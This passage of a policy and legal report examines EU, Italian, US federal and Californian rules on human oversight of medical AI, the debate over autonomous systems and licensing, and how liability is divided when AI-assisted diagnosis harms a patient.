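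Software can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Patients have more rights when software is high-risk because its use is on that list.

The Act calls the company that develops the system the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that the provider has to supply the tools for human oversight, and the deployer has to assign people to carry out that oversight.

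| | Main duties under the AI Act | Main duties under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Company (provider) | Manage risks, use suitable data, test accuracy, write instructions, make oversight possible | Obtain the device certificate, provide clinical evidence, report serious incidents |
| Hospital (deployer) | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs | Protect patients' data, organise care safely |
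| Employed doctor | None of her own | Treat patients with professional care |

A self-employed doctor who buys the program is its deployer and has the same duties as a hospital would. A hospital can also become a provider, for instance by setting up a general chatbot to read X-rays. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with the paperwork and testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

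### Article 14 on a busy ward

The Act's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require the company to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. They must also address foreseeable misuse, which could include a tired doctor treating an unmarked X-ray as normal. The company can build the safeguards into the product or tell the hospital what to do. Either way, it must enable the people overseeing the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

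The doctor needs to understand the system's limits and monitor it. For example, she needs to know that it often misses a collapsed lung when the patient was lying down for the X-ray. A short warning beside that kind of image would help her more than a long manual, which she won't consult at three in the morning. She also sees too few cases to notice the system's sensitivity falling from 90% to 80%, so someone else in the hospital has to look for that in several months of results.

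The Act requires the company to help doctors **remain aware of automation bias**, which it mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A paragraph about it in the instructions might satisfy this clause without changing what doctors do on the ward. The company could do more by letting doctors record their own reading before the AI's marks appear, if the ward has time for it.

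**The doctor should be able to interpret the output correctly.** If the program shows "30%" next to a mark, she should know whether that means 30 in 100 such marks turn out to be disease, and in which patients the company measured this. If it shows a heat map, she should also know that the map proves little.

The doctor must be able to disregard the program, or override or reverse its output, in any particular situation. For example, she can remove a false mark before it reaches the patient's record and misleads the next doctor. Even if the software allows this, a consultant who questions every override can discourage it.

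The system needs a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". If the X-ray program stops and images appear without marks, a doctor may think they are all clear. A safe halt therefore requires a notice on every image that the program is off. The hospital also needs someone on call at night who is authorized to switch it off for every ward.

These rules don't require the doctor to check every X-ray, or the company to show that oversight improves the results. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis.

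Regulators also have to decide how to test whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that the X-ray program has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and an experiment to find out whether doctors catch its mistakes. If 20 doctors each read ten X-rays with planted errors, the 200 readings would be enough to estimate the share of errors they catch to within about 7 percentage points. The estimate would be less precise if some doctors were much better than others.

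### Article 26 and the hospital

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". To be competent, the junior doctor has to be able to read a chest X-ray without the program's marks, or she can't tell when they are wrong. She also needs training on this program and enough authority to overrule it without waking a consultant.

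The article doesn't define support or mention time and staffing, and it lets hospitals organise their own resources. A hospital that gave the doctor only 30 seconds for each image could hardly claim to provide the necessary support. But a hospital could make one senior radiologist responsible for the whole program, like the head of department in the previous section, and treat the ward doctors as ordinary users.

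The hospital must also monitor the program as the company instructs. If it has reason to think the program puts patients at risk, it must tell the company and the authorities and stop using it. It must report serious incidents immediately. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the program's purpose, so it shouldn't feed children's X-rays to a program made for adults.

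Hospitals have to keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months is too short for a program that looks for tumours, because a missed tumour may be discovered only a year or two later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not find out what the program had shown the doctor.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26:

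| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not change the wording of either article. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU has to write requirements for AI into the product's own law. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so the high-risk rules still apply to them directly.

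By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where medical device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. It could decide that device law already covers the manufacturer's part of human oversight under Article 14, but it couldn't use this power to release hospitals from their own part under Article 26. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a decision to limit the requirements.

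Older products may be exempt from the high-risk rules. If the company sells even one copy of its X-ray program before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those rules, unless it significantly changes the design. A hospital using that model wouldn't have the duties in Article 26 either. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The exception doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, so two hospitals using the same program could have different duties.

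One duty already applies to hospitals. Since February 2025, organisations that use AI have had to address their staff's understanding of it. The original Act required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to help staff develop this knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The amendment also allows hospitals that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. A hospital could use such data to check whether the X-ray program misses more disease in some groups than in others.

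### The proposal to revise the device rules

A separate proposal, which the European Commission published on 16 December 2025, could change the position of medical devices much more. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would relax the risk classes for certain devices, end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and create new routes for breakthrough products.

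The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list, alongside machinery. Articles 14 and 26 would then no longer apply directly to the X-ray program. The EU could add something like Article 14 to device law, which already requires manufacturers to reduce user errors. Article 26, which requires the hospital to give overseers training and authority, would be harder to replace because device law mainly regulates manufacturers. The hospital's duty would disappear unless lawmakers put it elsewhere.

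The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. Member states' governments adopted their own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the governments must still agree on a single text, so the details may change.

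### The arguments over delay and simplification

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, and without a standard a company has to guess what will satisfy an assessor. A small company might decide to stop selling a useful program in Europe instead.

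Supporters of simplification add that medical devices already go through an outside assessment, so a second set of rules adds more paperwork than safety. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at an industry conference wanted a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendment doesn't go far enough. She calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that it allowed more time but left the Act's excessive demands in place.

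The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, opposes much of the device proposal. It warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It proposes lighter, cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven safety record instead of lower requirements for everyone. Its members earn money from independent checks and so have an interest in keeping them, while manufacturers have an interest in removing them.

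The delay covers the duties of both companies and hospitals. The lack of technical standards is a good reason to delay the companies' duties, but a weaker reason to delay the hospitals', because a hospital doesn't need a standard to train its doctors or decide who may switch a program off. The exemption for older models also gives companies a reason to put their products on the market before August 2028. It is uncertain how much the delay will harm patients, because the experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that human overseers catch most errors.

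### Decisions by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Under official guidelines, decisions about access to health services count as significant.

The article allows some exceptions, but they are narrower for health data. A hospital needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. It would probably need such consent or such a law to use an autonomous eye-screening machine that decides whether a patient should see a specialist.

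When Article 22 applies, the patient can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. A company must explain, in a way the person can understand, how it used her data, for example by telling her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

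### How a signature can weaken the patient's claim

Suppose the X-ray program misses a tumour, and the doctor glances at the unmarked image and signs the report. If that review counts as real human involvement, the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. The patient then can't use that article to demand a fresh decision by a person, and loses the right to information that goes with it. The doctor's signature may therefore protect the hospital from the patient's claim, even though the review didn't catch the program's mistake.

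The official guidelines on Article 22 and a 2023 Court of Justice ruling both limit this paradox. The guidelines don't accept a token gesture as human involvement. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider the relevant data. In the ruling, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that the program made the decision when a doctor approves nearly everything it produces, but it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to medicine. The patient would also have to find out how carefully the doctor had checked the program's output, and the hospital holds that evidence.

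Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage software but not the X-ray program. The hospital's duty under Article 26 to tell people that it is using AI also applies only to those uses.

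| Who decides | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-screening software alone | Applies if the effect on the patient is significant | Doesn't apply, unless the use is in Annex III |
| Doctor using the X-ray program | Doesn't apply if her review is real | Doesn't apply |
| Nurse using emergency triage software | Doesn't apply if the nurse's review is real | Applies, in practice from December 2027 |

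The patient with the missed tumour is therefore in the weakest position of the three, although her illness may be the most serious. She can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include what the program recorded about her, and national law may entitle her to an explanation from her doctor. If she sues, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (discussed in a later section) may help her obtain evidence.

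### Italy's law

Italy adopted Law 132 on artificial intelligence in September 2025, with the stated aim of a human-centred approach. Under Article 7, AI systems in healthcare support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision always remains with members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, which fills the gap the AI Act leaves for the X-ray program. Hospitals may not use AI to restrict access to care in a discriminatory way, and the systems must be reliable and regularly checked and updated. The law also provides for a national AI platform to support doctors, who are free to reject its suggestions.

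The rule requires a doctor to make the decision, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't require the doctor to look at the image, so the junior doctor's glance might satisfy it. It could also block useful systems. If referring a patient to a specialist is a medical decision, an eye-screening machine is not allowed to make it in Italy, even if patients would otherwise wait a year. A hospital might argue that a doctor made the decision in advance by choosing which results lead to a referral, but it is unclear whether an Italian court would accept this.

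It is also unclear how the rule fits with EU law, which generally doesn't let countries block a product that meets the common requirements. The Italian law states that it adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. Italy can argue that Article 7 regulates doctors, which is a national matter, and leaves companies free to sell their software.

### International texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure suitable transparency and oversight, and to give people a way to complain when AI seriously affects their human rights. It binds only states that ratify it, and needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to come into force. The treaty has no specific rule on who makes medical decisions, and states can choose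 how to apply its principles to private companies. Patients would therefore usually have to rely on the national law that implements it.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health says much more about medicine but is not legally binding. The first of its six principles is that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. It also recommends a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system during development and after hospitals start using it. This goes further than Article 14, which gives patients no part in oversight. A hospital that wants this kind of evaluation can require it in its contract with the developer.

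## What does American law require, and may an AI treat patients on its own?

US federal law doesn't require a doctor to approve what a medical AI system produces. It determines which products the government checks before sale, while each state decides who may practise medicine. A few systems already perform narrow tasks without a clinician, such as screening photographs of the eye. One policy group wants states to license companies whose software diagnoses and treats patients by itself.

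### Which decision support is a medical device?

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, and many devices need the agency's permission before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four conditions:

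| Condition | Sepsis alarm | Language model suggesting diagnoses to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Depends on its data (hourly heart rates count as a pattern) | Meets it with typed text, fails if it reads an X-ray |
| It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines | Usually meets it | Meets it if the information is reliable |
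| It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Fails | Meets it if it offers options |
| It lets her review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software | Fails | Hardest to meet |

The FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device because it warns of one life-threatening condition instead of offering the nurse options, and because she has to act too quickly to study the reasons for the warning first. A hospital may still use such an alarm, but its maker can't claim the exemption. The hypothetical version that sends orders straight to the infusion pump wouldn't qualify either, because it would replace the clinician's judgement.

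Whether the FDA enforces its device rules against a program can depend on how urgent the program's predictions are. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. But if the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

For less urgent decisions, whether software counts as a device depends largely on what the company shows the clinician. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, underlying data and methods, and validation results. It gives two examples of programs that search clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient. One ranks cancer drugs, provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can be exempt. The other ranks treatments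 for depression but does neither of these things, so it is a device.

The exemption therefore rewards companies for being open, whether or not their openness helps clinicians catch more errors. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, since people in a hurry have less time to consider other information. But Qazi and colleagues' trial showed that doctors also defer to software when they aren't in a hurry. Being able to read CORA's citations didn't reliably protect physicians from its wrong answers either.

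### Where language models fit

None of the FDA's examples is explicitly a language model, but the closest is a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a clinician to review. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such a program, even if it gives only one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

A retrieval tool that cites a guideline for each suggestion could reasonably be treated the same way. The case for a general chatbot is weaker, because a doctor often can't tell which sources its answer is based on, and its stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. Complexity alone wouldn't disqualify the chatbot, since the FDA asks for an understandable account of the sources, methods and testing, not every internal calculation.

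Rules that depend on what the maker intends are also hard to apply to language models. A company can sell a tool for non-urgent questions, but a doctor can still use it to ask whether a patient whose blood pressure is falling has sepsis.

Software that gives recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA still won't necessarily act against every patient chatbot, because under its other policies it leaves some lower-risk software alone.

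### Software that gives one answer

The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that recommends a single option. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list counted as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA still holds that software giving a specific output or directive doesn't qualify for the exemption. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Because this is a choice about enforcement, the FDA could reverse it without Congress.

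The FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, as National Law Review reports. The law firm Covington doesn't consider them a fundamental deregulation, because the agency kept many of its existing policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

The change could still matter a great deal for a program that recommends a single antibiotic, because the company has to judge whether any other would also be appropriate. If it wrongly concludes that none would, doctors get poor advice and the company avoids the review that might have found the mistake.

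### The clinician as the last check

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that American oversight leaves too much to the individual clinician. The FDA wants software to give clinicians enough information to judge each recommendation independently. Hospitals are supposed to test systems on their own patients, but many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff and rely on their clinicians instead. Both layers of oversight therefore depend on doctors and nurses who may have neither the time nor the training to find faults in the software.

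In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited duties to check AI systems, with training and support. In the long term, he wants the FDA to test some systems as independent tools that work with little supervision. Experts would audit random samples of cases after launch. He thinks such systems could bring care to places with few specialists and would cost less to run.

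The experiments described earlier support Price's criticism of the human check, but they don't show that software is ready to work without it. An auditor who reads a sample of records months later would also miss anything that was never recorded, such as a patient's decision to stop taking her tablets. Price's approach therefore suits tasks in which the software has nearly all the information that matters.

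### California's four bills

State law can regulate hospitals and clinicians directly. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI in healthcare and vetoed two others.

AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, became law in a weaker form than its supporters first proposed. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision-support tools, and that a licensed professional used independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta) — Oppose Unless Amended*, urged lawmakers on behalf of the state's hospitals to vote no, arguing that these tools save lives when clinicians stay at the forefront.

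By July, the bill required only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement, according to a later analysis by the Medical Board of California. The hospitals then dropped their opposition (California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*).

The difference matters for the radiologist who approves 100 reports an hour. The April version would have required her hospital to make sure that she used her judgement, while the final version requires it to take reasonable steps to make sure that she can. One could argue that she can't at 36 seconds per report, but the law sets no minimum time.

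AB 1979 also prohibits hospitals, clinics and medical practices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. A California clinic may therefore be barred from letting a product work on its own even if the FDA allows it. This restriction applies to the eye-screening machine only if the law reserves that kind of reading for a licensed professional. According to CalMatters, a physician who breaks these rules is accountable to the state's medical boards, and the relevant licensing board can ask a court to stop a violation.

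SB 503, the other bill Newsom signed, deals with bias. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that the bill requires developers and the organisations using their systems to identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased impact. The organisations must also keep monitoring. A duty like this might have led someone to examine the health-cost algorithm sooner.

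### Why the governor vetoed the other two

AB 2575 would have required hospitals to tell staff that they could override software when their judgement or the standard of care called for it, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). The bill would also have prohibited retaliation against staff who did so. A separate provision would have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by blaming a clinician who failed to override the system, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

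Newsom objected that the ban on retaliation would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Newsom's message didn't discuss the liability provision, as Bihorac notes.

His objection has some merit. Suppose a hospital disciplines a nurse for ignoring a sepsis alarm. To decide whether this was retaliation or a fair response to poor care, the commissioner might have to judge whether she was right to ignore it. Clinicians often reject good advice, as the reviews of red alerts in the Kenyan trial suggest, so hospitals need to be able to respond. But without protection, a nurse may follow an alarm she thinks is wrong because she could lose her job for disagreeing. The state could have kept the protection and sent clinical disputes to a medical or nursing board.

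SB 903, a mental health bill, would have allowed AI to score a patient's questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. If a clinic screened 1,000 people for depression and 850 had low scores, a professional would have had to approve all 850. This might have caught a few patients who played down their symptoms, but it would also have taken time from the 150 who had reported a problem. Newsom invited lawmakers to try again with a narrower bill.

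California still has rules for AI therapy despite the veto. Under AB 1979, a clinic can't have a chatbot independently provide therapy that the law reserves for a licensed therapist. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill (*Bill Analysis*, 2026). The restriction applies to hospitals, clinics and practices, so it doesn't clearly cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. AB 1979 also brings healthcare chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law, which protects what people tell them but doesn't improve their advice.

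### Insurers and denied care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. A wrong denial can delay or prevent treatment even when the patient's doctor has made the right decision. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the American Medical Association (AMA) believes insurers increasingly use AI for these decisions. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies against letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace a physician's review.

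Some states have legislated on this. Utah's SB 319 requires health professionals to base these decisions on independent medical judgement, not on an AI recommendation, according to *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, an article by Paubox, which sells services to healthcare organisations.

A rule like Utah's requires more than a signature, but regulators will find it hard to enforce. If an insurer's doctor agrees with 990 of 1,000 denials recommended by the software, the software may be very good, or the doctor may not be reading the files. A regulator could find out by giving independent doctors a sample of the same files without the software's recommendations and comparing their decisions with the insurer's.

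A state could also require human review only for denials, because software that wrongly denies a treatment may seriously harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. Automatic approvals would also get many patients treated sooner.

### Systems that already act alone

The eye-screening system for people with diabetes is the clearest American example of an autonomous medical system. Because it analyses images, it doesn't qualify for the decision-support exemption. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people, the system met performance targets the FDA had accepted in advance.

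Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes use the system and 200 of them have the eye damage it looks for. At the sensitivity and specificity given earlier (87.2% and 90.7%), it would send 248 people to an eye doctor, 174 of whom would have the damage. It would clear the other 752, but 26 of them, about 1 in 29, would have the damage too. Regular repeat screening could catch these cases later, though some people might lose sight in the meantime.

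The trial tested the whole decision, because no clinician could change the system's result. An autonomous system with a narrow task can therefore be easier to evaluate than an assistant whose value depends on who uses it.

Utah is testing AI for a different task, renewing prescriptions. Renewing a prescription is usually less risky than writing a new one, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. It can also keep patients from running out of medication while they wait for an appointment.

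But a renewal can become dangerous when something has changed. Suppose a man has taken the same blood pressure tablet for three years and his kidneys have started to fail. He feels well and truthfully reports no side effects. The software would need to check for a recent blood test before renewing the drug. If it didn't, it would make an error of omission that he couldn't detect. A doctor who approves renewals between appointments might make the same mistake, so the trial should compare the software with ordinary renewals, and count delays as well as errors.

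Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote about the trial in The Salt Lake Tribune and called for rigorous evaluation and meaningful oversight.

Utah can change its own rules on who may prescribe but can't waive federal device law. Software that decides whether to renew a prescription without a clinician doesn't fit the exemption for decision support, so the FDA could still intervene.

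### A licence for an AI provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would go much further than Utah's trial. It would let a state license a company to provide care through AI, including fully autonomous systems that diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes and criticizes the September version.

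A company would first receive a two-year provisional licence. The state would have 90 days to decide whether to grant it. If the state missed the deadline, the company would receive the licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. The company would get a full licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

The bill would also make the system hard to restrict. Two thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor would have to approve any rule that materially narrowed what an AI provider could do. Other licensing boards could not limit reliance on these services. The bill also includes liability protections, which the next section covers more fully.

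Supporters of licensing can make a good case based on access, cost and measured performance. A county with no doctor could get some care at once, and treating each additional patient with software costs little. A state can also measure software's performance more precisely than a doctor's. It can run the same program on thousands of test cases and then track its results with patients, whereas few doctors could see enough similar patients for a precise estimate of their error rate.

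Ninety days is very little time to measure this, though. Suppose a careful doctor makes a seriously harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 consultations. Software would have to complete about 3,000 consultations without such an error before the state could be 95% confident that its error rate was lower than the doctor's. If it made one, the state would need more cases. The provisional period could supply them, but the patients treated during it would in effect be taking part in the test.

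The state would also have to test the system with real patients, because a licensing test based on written cases would have missed most of the problem that Bean and colleagues found when ordinary people used the chatbots.

### The American Medical Association's position

The AMA's policy of November 2026 rejects licensing AI as a physician. The AMA says the policy draws a "clear line" between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine. The policy followed *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), put to the AMA in March, which proposed model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care.

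But the association hasn't ruled out every form of official authorisation. In its October framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, it says such systems should gain authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Bihorac notes that the AMA defines "licensure" in a footnote as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. So the AMA would authorise a system for a particular function, while the Cicero Institute would license a company as a provider.

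The distinction matters because a provider's licence could cover many tasks, some with much weaker evidence than others. Permission to screen for diabetic eye disease rests on evidence about that task, which doesn't show whether the same company can treat chest pain. Bihorac adds that a state can question and discipline a doctor over a particular choice, but can only fine a company or take away its licence.

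In June, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", but this doesn't settle which tasks software may do alone. Taken literally, the principle would count against both the eye-screening machine and Utah's renewals, however well they performed. The October framework fits both better, because under it a state could approve renewals of one group of drugs after independent testing, publish the results and withdraw permission if errors increased. It could later do the same for another group, without deciding whether the software was practising medicine.

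## Who answers when a patient is harmed?

A doctor, a hospital and a developer may each owe compensation when AI contributes to an injury, but courts have hardly begun to decide how to divide it among them. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older rules. Under negligence law, a patient must show that someone took too little care and that this caused the injury. Under product liability law, the patient must show that a defect in a product caused the injury, but the maker may have to pay even if it was careful.

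Suppose a man of 50 arrives at hospital with a weak arm and slurred speech. A clot-dissolving drug may help him if a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, but if he is bleeding into his brain, it can make the bleeding much worse. The hospital has software for detecting bleeds, and a radiologist reads his CT scan. She reports no bleeding, so he gets the drug. He was in fact bleeding, and the drug leaves him with permanent brain damage.

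### The standard of care

A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis is negligent only if she fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts decide this. Under Bolam, a 1957 case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Under Bolitho, a 1997 case, that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can find that a common practice is out of date. Guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, is strong evidence of good practice, and a doctor who departs from it has to explain why.

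### Four ways to miss the same bleed

The software marked nothing and the radiologist agreed, so she might have followed wrong advice. Berz thinks relying on the software is reasonable at first sight if NICE has recommended it for this purpose. Relying on it is harder to defend if the instructions say that it misses small bleeds, or if the man's symptoms suggested a bleed. Using the software also doesn't excuse her for overlooking something that any competent radiologist would have seen on the scan.

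The radiologist might instead have rejected correct advice, mistaking the spot the software marked for a harmless calcium deposit. Berz argues that this wouldn't be negligent just because the software has a better average record, since a program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this one. Berz would require the radiologist to justify rejecting the mark only if the software was lawful and suitable for this patient, a body like NICE had endorsed it, and the radiologist could understand in medical terms why it had marked that spot.

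The last condition is questionable. Berz suggests that heat maps and input scores could meet it, but an unreliable explanation could give the radiologist a bad reason to dismiss a correct mark. The software's tested error rate would better indicate how seriously she should have taken the mark.

In another version, the software was available but the radiologist never opened it. The man would have to prove that using it would probably have prevented the mistake. If the software was approved and endorsed, and its limits were disclosed, Berz would expect the radiologist to have a better reason for not using it than general unease about AI, such as a patient unlike those it was designed for. If the hospital had never bought the software, a claim would be harder. NHS guidance lists 29 steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary, so a hospital can have good reasons for not having it yet.

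Finally, the bleed might have been too faint for any radiologist to see. The developer claims that its software can find such bleeds, but the software reported none, and the radiologist approved the result. Looking longer wouldn't have helped, so the man has little basis for blaming her unless something other than the scan should have made her suspicious.

The hospital, as her employer, would usually have to pay for the radiologist's own negligence. The man could also try to show that the hospital or the developer was itself at fault:

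| What the radiologist did | Possible claim against the hospital | Possible claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | It didn't test the software locally or pass on warnings | The software missed more bleeds than it should, or the instructions hid a known weakness |
| Rejected right advice | It ignored a flood of false alarms that taught staff to dismiss marks | Weak, unless the design made correct marks easy to dismiss |
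| Never opened the software | It didn't train staff to use it | Very weak, because nobody used the product |
| Approved a result she couldn't check | It treated her signature as a safeguard without testing the software | The software couldn't do what the developer claimed |

### Claims for following and for overriding

According to Berz, doctors don't yet have a general duty to follow AI, but she expects this to change gradually. Regulatory approval allows doctors to use a tool, endorsement by a body like NICE may mean they need a reason not to use it, and using it may eventually become part of ordinary competence. Froomkin and colleagues, whom she quotes, go further and predict that malpractice law will require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better than people.

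Until the standard of care is settled, a doctor could be sued for following the software when it is wrong or for overriding it when it is right. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, argue that this pressure affects care long before anyone sues. They cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively because of legal worries. The survey wasn't about AI, but a doctor worried about being sued might follow the software simply because agreement seems easier to defend, which would add to automation bias.

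In principle, a court should judge the doctor's reasons at the time, not whether the software later turned out to be right. Jurors may find this hard.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. These percentages come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software.

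Participants were much less likely to blame the radiologist when they knew about the AI's errors. When they learned that half of the AI's alerts were false, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%. When they learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, the share who blamed a radiologist who had agreed with it fell from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A hospital that measures its software's error rates may therefore protect its doctors in court as well as its patients.

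A later experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient was then given a clot-dissolving drug, which caused irreversible damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, she read it both before and after. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

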